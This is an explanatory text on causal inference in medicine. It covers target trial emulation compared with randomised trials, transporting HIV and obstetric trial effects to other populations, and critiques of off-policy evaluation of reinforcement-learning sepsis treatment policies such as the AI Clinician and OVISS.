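Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, gathered every emulation of a named trial they could find from 2010 to 2025. The *BMJ* published the review on 19 May 2026 with 107 pairs of emulations and trials. A correction in July removed one pair and fixed several data errors, which changed the overall correlation from 0.59 to 0.58 but not the conclusions.

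| Corrected figures | All 106 pairs | 62 closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trial results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Standardised difference agreement | 79% | 87% |

The review also calculated a ratio of ratios, which is the emulation's result divided by the trial's. It averaged 0.97 over all pairs (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03; 0.96 before the correction), so the emulations showed no clear overall bias in either direction. An average close to 1 is limited evidence of accuracy, however. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies compared with randomized controlled trials* (2021) found a median ratio of 0.92 for observational drug studies in general, most of which did not set out to copy a particular trial. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average, so a doctor relying on a single emulation could still be misled.

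Some groups of emulations did err in a consistent direction:

| Group | Pairs | Ratio of ratios | Compared with the trials, treatments looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in veins | 9 | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) | Better |
| Major cardiovascular events | 29 | 0.91 (0.85–0.98) | Better |
| Respiratory outcomes | 5 | 1.20 (1.03–1.40) | Worse |
| Insurance claims data | 50 | 0.89 (0.81–0.98) | Better |

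(The review describes ratios below 1 as "underestimating" treatment effects. But it converted every outcome to a harmful one, so a lower ratio means fewer bad outcomes and a more favourable picture of the treatment.)

All five respiratory pairs appear to come from RCT-DUPLICATE, so the respiratory result is not independent evidence. The review also did not fully confirm the explanation that Heyard and colleagues proposed. Stopping an existing treatment made no measurable difference across the 106 pairs, and the best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in how far emulated results differed from trial results.

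The review gives some support to the distinction between close and loose emulations. RCT-DUPLICATE's team had drawn up the criteria after the fact, which made it easier to find a pattern in their own results. The review applied the same criteria to pairs that came mostly from other projects, and the closer emulations again agreed better with their trials.

### Two forecasts

Knowing the trial's result can influence an emulation, from the choice of stand-in for a placebo to the decision to publish. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had publicly registered a protocol, so nobody knows how many failed emulations went unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which 16 observational studies, published before the corresponding trials, markedly overestimated the treatments' effects. Those studies were not explicit emulations, but the result is a reason to want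 emulations that forecast trial results before they are known.

RCT-DUPLICATE planned to predict the results of seven ongoing trials and had completed two of these predictions by 2023. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the emulation predicted a hazard ratio for cardiovascular events of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05), and the trial found 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). PRONOUNCE compared the cardiovascular safety of two prostate cancer drugs, degarelix and leuprolide. Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Evidence Prediction of a Phase IV Oncology Trial*, registered their protocol and ran the analysis on 24 May 2021, three months before the trial's results came out. They predicted a hazard ratio of 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93), and the trial found 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79).

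Both forecasts passed all three tests, and nobody could have tuned them to the trial results. But the tests were easy to pass. Neither trial found a significant difference, so a guess of "no effect" would have passed too. PRONOUNCE recorded only 26 cardiovascular events, and its interval was so wide that almost any plausible prediction would have fallen inside it. For deaths alone, the forecast and the trial estimated effects in opposite directions (1.41 and 0.84), although both estimates were very uncertain. In CAROLINA, the comparison before matching had already given 0.92, so the forecast hardly tested whether the method can remove confounding.

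A second team, Wallach, Deng and colleagues, made its own forecast for PRONOUNCE in *Real-world Cardiovascular Outcomes Associated With Degarelix vs Leuprolide for Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2021). They matched 2,226 men and also found no significant difference. A harder test would be a large trial in which the drug has a clear effect and the raw records suggest the wrong answer.

### From a track record to a new question

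The same procedure can test any method of answering intervention questions, including a learned simulator. Researchers choose a set of randomised trials, ideally including some that are still running. They fix the method before comparing its answers with the trial results, then score it on several measures against simple baselines such as "no effect" and the unadjusted comparison.

It is harder to judge whether this record applies to a question that no trial has addressed. RCT-DUPLICATE's record is strongest for comparisons between two drugs prescribed to similar outpatients, with an outcome that claims data capture reliably and an effect that appears early. A comparison between a drug and no treatment is much less like those cases. Fan, Yang and colleagues emulated trials of this kind in British patients with heart failure, comparing beta-blockers and digoxin with usual care. They tried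 four ways of adjusting for confounding, including a deep learning model, and none reproduced the trial results. They had included beta-blockers because trials show a benefit, but in the emulations the drugs appeared neutral or harmful.

Few such comparisons exist for interventions other than drugs. Of the review's 106 pairs, 99 concerned drugs, five surgery and two medical devices, and the review excluded changes in behaviour or policy.

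Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a way to estimate a treatment's effect in people a trial left out, such as pregnant women or the very old. Researchers first reproduce the trial's result among patients like those in the trial, then apply the same protocol and data to the people left out. A match in the first step is good evidence that the data and analysis work for patients like those in the trial, but weaker evidence that they work for the others. Doctors may have different reasons for treating a frail 90-year-old, and the records may not include those reasons.

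## From trial patients to other patients: transporting an HIV treatment effect

A randomised trial measures a treatment's effect in the people who joined it, but doctors use the result to treat other people. Transportability is the question of whether an effect learned in one population holds in another, and after what adjustment. Researchers often call it generalisability when the trial's participants come from the population of interest. The standard example is a reanalysis of a 1990s HIV trial.

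### The trial and its reweighting

ACTG 320 tested whether adding indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, to two older drugs would keep people with HIV alive and free of AIDS for longer. *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) reported on 1,156 patients in the United States and Puerto Rico. Over a median of 38 weeks, 33 of the 577 patients on three drugs (6%) developed AIDS-defining illnesses or died, compared with 63 of the 579 on two drugs (11%). The hazard ratio was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.76).

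These patients were already seriously ill. To enter the trial, they had to have no more than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood and at least three months of earlier treatment with zidovudine. Half had taken it for 21 months or more. They were 39 years old on average; 83% were men and 28% were African American.

In *Generalizing evidence from randomized clinical trials to target populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) asked what the trial's results would have been among people newly infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 27% of these people were women, about 45% were black and about a third were under 30.

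Cole and Stuart pooled the trial's records with the figures for the newly infected and fitted a logistic regression to predict from age, sex and race whether a person had been in the trial. They then used inverse probability weighting, which gave more weight to a young black woman, of whom the trial had few, than to a middle-aged white man. Weighting changed the hazard ratio from 0.51 (0.33 to 0.77) to 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00), so the treatment still looked effective, but a little less so and with more uncertainty.

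The weights adjusted for age, sex and race but not for disease stage. Someone infected recently usually has a CD4 count well above 200 and has never taken zidovudine. The trial included no such people, so reweighting cannot supply evidence about them. The figure of 0.57 therefore describes a group with the ages, sexes and races of the newly infected but the damaged immune systems of the trial's patients. Applying it to the newly infected requires assuming that the hazard ratio is the same at much higher CD4 counts.

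### Why a correct effect can be wrong elsewhere

An effect modifier is a characteristic that changes the size of a treatment's effect. If its distribution differs between two populations, the average effect will usually differ too. In this invented example, the modifier is age.

| Invented data | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Reduction | Share of trial | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
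| Young | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 80% | 30% |
| Old | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 20% | 70% |

The treatment reduces risk in the trial by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points. In the target population, the reduction would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points, more than twice as large. The trial result is correct for its own patients, but it doesn't carry over directly because randomisation only makes the treated and untreated groups similar to each other, not to patients outside the trial.

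The calculation for the target population is the transport formula:

*effect in target = Σₓ [E(Y | A = 1, x, trial) − E(Y | A = 0, x, trial)] × P(x | target)*

This is the standardisation formula from the pneumonia discussion, except that the effects come from the trial and the group sizes from the target population. Researchers therefore need only the characteristics *x* from the target population, not its outcomes.

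The trial must first satisfy the usual three conditions for estimating an effect, which randomisation largely secures. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* describes two further assumptions, both strong. Exchangeability between trial and target means that, among people with the same *x*, the treatment works as well on average outside the trial as in it. Positivity of participation means that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. ACTG 320 fails positivity for anyone with a high CD4 count.

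Researchers can meet the positivity condition by narrowing the target population. *Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* transported the results of a trial in Senegal to only 129 of the country's 433 communes. It excluded 247 communes where the standard preventive treatment differed from the trial's and another 57 that were more densely populated than the trial site.

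Weighting gives the same answer as the formula. When the target population is separate from the trial, Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) recommend weighting each participant by the odds of belonging to the target rather than the trial. In the example, each young patient counts as 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 of a person and each old one as 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. If the trial had 1,000 patients, its 200 old ones would carry 70% of the weight, and the estimate would be roughly as precise as one from 390 equally weighted patients. The same loss of precision widened Cole and Stuart's confidence interval.

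### Ratios and differences

Whether something modifies an effect depends on how researchers measure the effect. Hammer and colleagues reported results separately for patients with up to 50 CD4 cells and for those with 51 to 200. The hazard ratios were almost identical, at 0.49 and 0.51. But the third drug cut the risk of AIDS or death by 9.5 percentage points in the sicker group (from 20.0% to 10.5%) and by 2.5 points in the other (from 5.3% to 2.8%). A clinic could therefore ignore CD4 counts within this range when estimating the hazard ratio, but would need them to estimate how many patients the drug would protect from AIDS or death.

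Transporting a treatment effect can also change the hazard ratio while leaving the difference in rates almost the same. Mollan, Pence and colleagues (2021) transported the results of four HIV trials to patients in routine care to estimate how much the drug efavirenz increases suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The hazard ratio fell by more than 20%, to 1.8 (0.9 to 4.4), while the difference in rates went from 5.1 to 5.4 extra cases per 1,000 person-years.

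*Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) cites a study of many trials which found that relative effects often do not carry over between populations with different baseline risks. Doctors commonly assume that they do, and multiply the ratio from a trial by the local risk. An alternative is to transport the risk under each treatment separately and then compare the risks on any scale. This requires more data because researchers must adjust for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the populations, including things that leave the treatment's benefit unchanged.

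### Selection diagrams

To use the formula, researchers must decide which characteristics belong in *x*, and including every available variable is not always safe. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, developed selection diagrams so that researchers can make this choice before looking at the data.

A selection diagram starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Researchers then add a node labelled *S*, with an arrow into every variable that may behave differently in the two populations. Researchers who leave a variable unmarked are claiming that the same mechanism produces it in both populations. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) works through three diagrams. In the formulas, *P* refers to the study population and *P\** to the target.

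- **The populations differ in age.** The *S* arrow points to age, *z*, and the answer is the transport formula: *P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)*.
- **They differ in a sign of age, but not in age itself.** Suppose two towns have residents of the same ages, but people in one of them dye their hair. The effect carries over unchanged. Reweighting by grey hair would treat one town as younger and create an error.
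- **They differ in how the body responds to treatment.** A drug *x* prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, *z*, and lowers it less in one population. Researchers then need data on blood pressure among people in the target population who take the drug: *P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)*.

If an *S* arrow points directly at the outcome, patients who match on every measured characteristic may still respond differently in the two places, for example because one has better emergency care. No adjustment of the trial results can then give the effect in the target population. Researchers would have to estimate it there, using a new trial or records without unmeasured confounding.

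Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain *do*. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that an effect is transportable if and only if these rules can turn it into an expression in which *S* never appears alongside a *do*. When the rules can do this, Bareinboim and Pearl's procedure also produces the formula. But the test relies on the diagram being correct, and people draw the diagram from their knowledge of the subject.

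### A recalibrated model can keep the wrong effect

Hospitals often find that a prediction model developed elsewhere performs worse on their own patients, as Michigan did with the Epic Sepsis Model. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the model's predictions to match local outcomes but can correct the predicted risks without correcting the estimated treatment effect.

Suppose developers train a model on the invented trial, with treatment but not age as an input. It predicts a risk of 14% without treatment and 10.4% with it. At a hospital that serves the target population, nobody has yet received the treatment and 24% of patients have the bad outcome. Staff recalibrate the model by a common method, adding a constant to its predicted log-odds. It now correctly predicts 24% without treatment, but it predicts 18.4% with treatment when the true risk is 16.4%. The model therefore predicts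 a benefit of 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.6.

If the staff had instead added ten percentage points to every prediction, the model would have been just as well calibrated on their patients and would have predicted a benefit of 3.6 points. The hospital cannot tell from its data which version is better because none of its patients has had the treatment. Conversely, a treatment that lowered everyone's risk by two points would have the same effect in both populations, even if a risk model from one were badly miscalibrated in the other.

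Some published checks of transportability test only the risk. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, a review by Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), includes one study that compared adjusted survival among American cancer patients with survival in Canada. Another compared deaths in a trial's control group with deaths among similarly treated patients in routine care. Good agreement in such a study does not show that the difference between two treatments would carry over.

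### When researchers could check the answer

Manke-Reimers and colleagues found 64 studies that had transported an effect by the end of 2024. Most of the studies aimed mainly to introduce new methods, and only 20 set out to answer a practical question. Nine of those 20 had full data on treatments and outcomes in the target population, which are needed to compare the transported effect with the observed one.

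A direct check came from two trials of 17-OHPC, a synthetic hormone injected weekly to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the first trial, Meis (2003), 36.3% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The FDA approved the drug on condition that a second trial confirmed the benefit. That trial, PROLONG (2020), followed the same protocol and found no benefit, with 23.1% on the drug and 21.9% on placebo giving birth before 37 weeks. The manufacturer withdrew the drug.

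The leading explanation was that the two trials enrolled different kinds of women. Meis recruited only in the United States, and 59% of its participants were black. PROLONG recruited mainly in Eastern Europe, and 7% of its participants were black. Fewer women in PROLONG had a history of several premature births. *Clarifying contradictions* (Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by transporting each trial's effect to the other's participants. It used an ensemble of machine-learning models to adjust for ten characteristics, including age, race, smoking and previous premature births.

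| Change in risk of premature birth, in percentage points | Meis participants | PROLONG participants |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in that trial, adjusted | −17.5 (−27.2 to −7.8) | 1.0 (−3.1 to 4.8) |
| Transported from the other trial | 5.2 (−17.3 to 18.1) | −18.6 (−55.9 to 8.8) |

The two figures in each column would be close if the measured differences explained the conflict, but each transported estimate stayed near the result of the trial it came from. This failure is inconclusive because the intervals are very wide and the gap between observed and transported effects was compatible with zero in both directions, though only just for Meis participants. Restricting PROLONG to its American participants did not resolve the conflict either.

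The lower risk in PROLONG is also a poor explanation by itself. Meis found that the drug multiplied the risk by 0.66. Applied to PROLONG's placebo risk of 21.9%, that ratio predicts a reduction of about 7 percentage points. Even 0.81, the weakest benefit in Meis's confidence interval, predicts a reduction of about 4 points, but PROLONG's confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 3.

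Virkud and colleagues suspect effect modifiers that neither trial measured, such as access to good care. They also say the Meis trial may have exaggerated the benefit by chance. In that trial, 41% of the placebo group had had more than one premature birth, compared with 28% of the treated group. They adjusted for this, but correcting for a similar imbalance in something unmeasured, such as a short cervix, could weaken the risk ratio to 0.84 (0.69 to 1.04). If so, the transport method was applied to an effect estimate that was already wrong.

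Joining a trial can itself change people's outcomes, for example through closer monitoring or reminders to take pills. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) shows that the standard transport conditions therefore do not guarantee that a transported effect will match the target trial's own result. The two will match if taking part has no effect on outcomes, has the same effect in both trials, or does not alter the difference between the treatments. A mismatch is thus weaker evidence against the transport than it seems. A match between two closely supervised trials also would not show that the effect holds in ordinary clinics.

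Another check used routine care as the target. PAC-Man was a British trial of a catheter that doctors thread into the artery of the lung to monitor critically ill patients. In *Using Synergies between Survey Statistics and Causal Inference to Improve Transportability*, Elliott, Carrol and colleagues transported its results from 1,013 trial patients to 1,052 others who had received the catheter in British intensive care. In the trial, 22% of patients were in teaching hospitals, compared with 41% of the others. The estimated effect was −4.3 points in the trial, 0.2 after weighting and 6.8 with a method based on predicting outcomes. These estimates differed on whether the catheter helped or harmed, and none was clearly different from zero.

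Because all 1,052 patients had received the catheter, Elliott and colleagues could compare their actual outcomes with predictions from the trial data. The predictions were too optimistic by 8.4 points. A gap that large could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.16), but it suggests that trial patients did better than others with the same recorded characteristics. The estimated effect also depends on how patients like these would have done *without* the catheter, which nobody observed. If the trial-based predictions for that case were too optimistic by the same amount, the errors cancel and the estimate stays at 6.8, but if they were right, it becomes 15.1.

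### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Elliott and colleagues did a sensitivity analysis, which means they calculated the answer under several assumptions. This matters a great deal here because trials and population datasets often have few variables in common (Ackerman, 2019). Ackerman distinguishes modifiers recorded only in the trial from modifiers recorded in neither source.

The first case is fairly easy to handle. If the invented trial recorded age but the target hospital did not, the benefit in the target is 10 − 8*p* points, where *p* is the share of young patients. If staff are confident that *p* is between 20% and 60%, they can conclude that the benefit is between 5.2 and 8.4 points. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* extends this reasoning to more complex models and to effects measured as ratios.

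When neither source recorded the modifier, researchers have to guess how much it changes the effect and how much more common it is in one population than in the other. In a simple additive model, the error is the product of these two numbers. Suppose some unrecorded gene adds 5 points to the benefit and, among people of the same age, is 30 percentage points rarer in the target population than in the trial. The true benefit is then 7.6 − 5 × 0.3 = 6.1 points. A gene that added 15 points would have to be about 51 percentage points rarer to eliminate the benefit. Doctors can judge whether such a gene is plausible, but researchers cannot determine this from the data.

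For ACTG 320, the CD4 count looks like the first case, since the trial recorded it but it was missing from Cole and Stuart's target data. But varying the shares of patients with counts below and above 50 would cover only people with counts of at most 200. For newly infected people, a sensitivity analysis would have to assume a range of effects at higher counts, and the trial provides no evidence for choosing that range.

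## The AI Clinician: judging a treatment policy from records of other doctors' decisions

Alerts like Epic's warn doctors that a patient may have sepsis but don't tell them how to treat it. In intensive care, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) to raise blood pressure, and repeatedly adjust the doses as the patient gets better or worse. They disagree widely about how much of each to give. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every condition a patient might be in. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under a policy, using records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement instead.

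### Learning doses from 17,083 admissions

The AI Clinician is the best-known policy of this kind. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They summarised each patient's first days of sepsis in four-hour steps, using 48 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age.

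- **States:** a clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar patients.
- **Actions:** five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 combinations.
- **Reward:** a record earned +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

The team then counted how often each state followed each pairing of state and dose. The resulting table of probabilities, *T(s′ | s, a)*, is a small action-conditioned world model. They used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that bring the most reward over time, to pick the best dose in each state according to the table. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy would recommend only doses that doctors had used fairly often.

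They repeated this 500 times with different random portions of the data. They kept the policy that scored best on the patients they had held back, then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, with patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

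A gap that large would correspond to cutting mortality by more than half. That should have raised suspicion, since Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over 10 to 15 years to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed to reduce mortality.

### Lowest mortality where doctors agreed

The paper's other main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones, and rose the further the doses were above or below them. A graph of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses is U-shaped, with its lowest point at zero.

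Ordinary confounding by severity can produce the same curve for a worthless policy, such as never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors. The patients whose care matched that policy are those whom doctors judged well enough to need neither, so few of them died. Sicker patients got higher doses and died more often, so mortality rises with distance from the policy's recommended dose of zero.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), using a similar learned policy and patients from the same Boston database. They drew the curve for their policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. They looked alike partly because most recorded doses were small and a few were enormous, so every recommendation below the top dose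 level was practically zero on the graph's scale.

### Reweighting the doctors' records

Off-policy evaluation is a more serious attempt to answer the interventional question. Let *π_b(a | s)* be the probability that doctors chose dose *a* in state *s*, and *π_e(a | s)* the probability that the new policy would choose it. Each patient's record has a total reward *R*. The new policy's value is what the average *R* would be if every patient were treated according to *π_e*.

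Importance sampling estimates this by giving more weight to records that look as if the new policy had produced them:

*w = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)*

*V = (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ*

This is the same inverse probability weighting as in the liver transplant study, with one factor for each decision. At every step, it requires positivity and no confounding beyond what the recorded state captures. The analyst must also estimate *π_b* correctly, because the records don't include the probabilities with which doctors chose each treatment.

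Even if all of that holds, few records will follow the policy at every step. Suppose a policy always recommends the same dose, and doctors chose that dose 20% of the time at each of five steps. The share of records that follow the policy throughout is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000. Each of these gets a weight of 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125, and all the others get zero. If four of 10,000 records match and all four patients survive, the estimated survival rate is 4 × 3,125 / 10,000 = 125%. The chance that none of the 10,000 records matches is 4%. With 13 steps, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data, one record in 1.2 billion would match.

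Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. The estimate can then never exceed 100%, but it is still an average over three or four people. The method also introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

Effective sample size is a measure of how many equally weighted records would give about the same precision:

*n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²*

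Here the effective sample size is about 3. Gottesman and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of records with nonzero weight, which gives the same answer in this example but can be far too high in others. The difference matters for the AI Clinician's evaluation, because Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy in a way that gave every record some weight. For the test, the policy took the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. Softening the five-step policy in this way, with the 1% spread over the other doses in the proportions doctors used, gives all 10,000 records nonzero weight but raises the effective sample size only from 3.2 to 3.5.

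### Asking the model, and correcting it

A second approach is to let the learned model play the policy forward. The value of being in state *s* is

*V(s) = Σₐ π_e(a | s) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]*

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. This model-based estimate uses all the records and varies much less from sample to sample. In exchange, it assumes that *T* gives the true effects of the doses, and that the current state contains everything about a patient's past that matters for the future. The first assumption fails if, for example, the sickest patients within a state got the most vasopressor.

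The errors also tend to make the policy look better than it is. An algorithm that picks the best-looking dose in each of 750 states will often pick one that looks good by chance. Gottesman and colleagues' model estimated the value of its own policy at about 70, even though a value of about 50 would mean that no patients died.

Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's forecast and uses the real records to correct it. Let *Q(s, a)* be the model's forecast of total reward after dose *a* in state *s*, *V(s)* the average of *Q* over the doses the policy would choose, *rₜ* the reward at step *t*, and *ρₜ* the ratio *π_e / π_b* for that step. Working backwards from the end of a patient's record, where *D* is zero:

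*Dₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]*

The bracket is the model's error on what happened. Averaging *D* at the first step over all patients estimates the policy's value, and the estimate is right in large samples if either the model or the ratios are right. But both depend on the same recorded state, so double robustness doesn't protect against severity that nobody recorded. If doctors didn't give the recommended dose, *ρₜ* is zero and the correction disappears, leaving only the model's forecast.

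### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues ran these methods on 3,855 test patients. Only 25 of them, on average, had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps (about 15 hours) instead of the usual 13 (about 52 hours). Even a policy of always giving the dose that doctors most often gave in that state left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

The estimators also disagreed. A weighted doubly robust estimate appeared to favour the learned policy over the doctors, though Gottesman and colleagues thought the model had biased it upward. That advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without the model. Never treating anyone then appeared to be the best policy, because the only records that match that policy throughout come from patients who never needed treatment.

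The AI Clinician's own results showed the same anomaly. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation because of a worse possibility. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critical patients, so a policy that did would score well, because the evaluation would give nearly zero weight to the records of those who died.

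The learned policy also depends on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The advice for the same patient would therefore often have depended on the random starting point. The algorithms also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive care and many had died, so minimal treatment, which the records hardly covered, looked better.

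Jeter and colleagues were particularly worried about the four-hour steps because vasopressors act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from the drug.

Their own reanalysis used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. The learned policy again scored far above the doctors, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They argued that a policy can keep hard cases from lowering its score simply by differing from the doctors in them, because those records then carry almost no weight in the score.

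### The reply

Three of the AI Clinician's developers had co-written Gottesman and colleagues' paper, published before their own, so they knew how fragile these estimates were. They answered Jeter and colleagues point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

Some of the answers are persuasive. Jeter and colleagues tested a different model on a fraction of the patients, and excluded everyone for whom the hard decision was whether to start a drug at all. A single odd patient is also weak evidence against the algorithm. Jeter and colleagues wanted the algorithm rewarded for restoring blood pressure, but in some trials, treatments that improved such short-term measurements led to worse survival. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use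 on patients and needed prospective trials.

They explained that weighted importance sampling had scored the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, so its value could not be compared with those of the other policies. They added that the same bias could not be raising the AI Clinician's score, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That doesn't follow, because the score of a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still depend on the few patients whose treatment happened to match it. Gottesman and colleagues' 25 short-stay patients show how unusual such patients can be.

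They also argued that the policy stayed close to normal practice, because in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended dose. But 5% is a low threshold. If doctors chose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of five steps, only about 3 records in 10 million would follow the policy throughout. In the other 237 states, at most 5% of decisions matched.

Finally, to show that the transition table fitted the data, they simulated 2.5 million patients and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. But the simulated patients received doses according to the doctors' policy, so the test shows only that the table reproduces the care it was built from. It doesn't test the table's predictions for patients treated in a new way, which were the predictions that mattered.

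### When to start vasopressin

A more recent policy addresses a much narrower decision. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines don't define when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose every hour between starting vasopressin and waiting. They trained it on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

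| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Typical time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Estimates from weighted importance sampling favoured the rule, including when deaths were the only outcome considered. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

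OVISS was a more careful study than the AI Clinician. It compared only two actions, used three outside datasets, and included checks for hidden confounding. One check tested whether vasopressin was associated with a patient dying in an odd or even time block, an outcome it could not affect. As expected, there was no significant association.

Another check was the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. It was 1.46, so the confounder would need to make both agreement with the rule and death (or survival) about 1.46 times as likely. A weaker confounder, with a value of about 1.27 calculated from the upper confidence limit, would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Such a confounder is easy to imagine, because the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. *ABC'S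 of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) also lists antibiotics and culture results as omissions.

The mortality result also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer significant with two-hour steps, with equal weights for the parts of the reward, or with *γ* lowered from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11).

According to Murray and colleagues, the algorithm lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 when the norepinephrine dose fell, so repeated small gains could outweigh a death. Vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so a rule that starts it early will gain points whether or not more patients survive. Murray and colleagues also object that OVISS compared its rule only with simple rules that start vasopressin late, such as at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7. A threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison.

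A small study of such a threshold shows that lower mortality when doctors follow a rule can be weak evidence for the rule. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) studied 155 patients in a unit whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't, and the difference remained after adjustment. The OVISS rule would often have started vasopressin at doses where this protocol told doctors to wait, yet mortality was lower when doctors' decisions matched either rule. Both results could be causal, since never giving vasopressin to a patient on a high norepinephrine dose would break both rules. But doctors may depart from any sensible rule mostly when a case is unusual or going badly, and de Nadal warns that confounding could explain the finding.

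### Doctors with the advice in front of them

Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that doctors would always follow the policy. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, on the premise that a recommendation matters only if someone acts on it.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested both the advice and the response to it. Their model for fluids and vasopressors did better than doctors on 6,928 held-out patients, by a weighted importance sampling estimate of 2.97 points (1.22 to 4.61). Averaging over all patients hid the fact that this advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors most want help. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimate was −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38), significantly worse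 than for the other patients.

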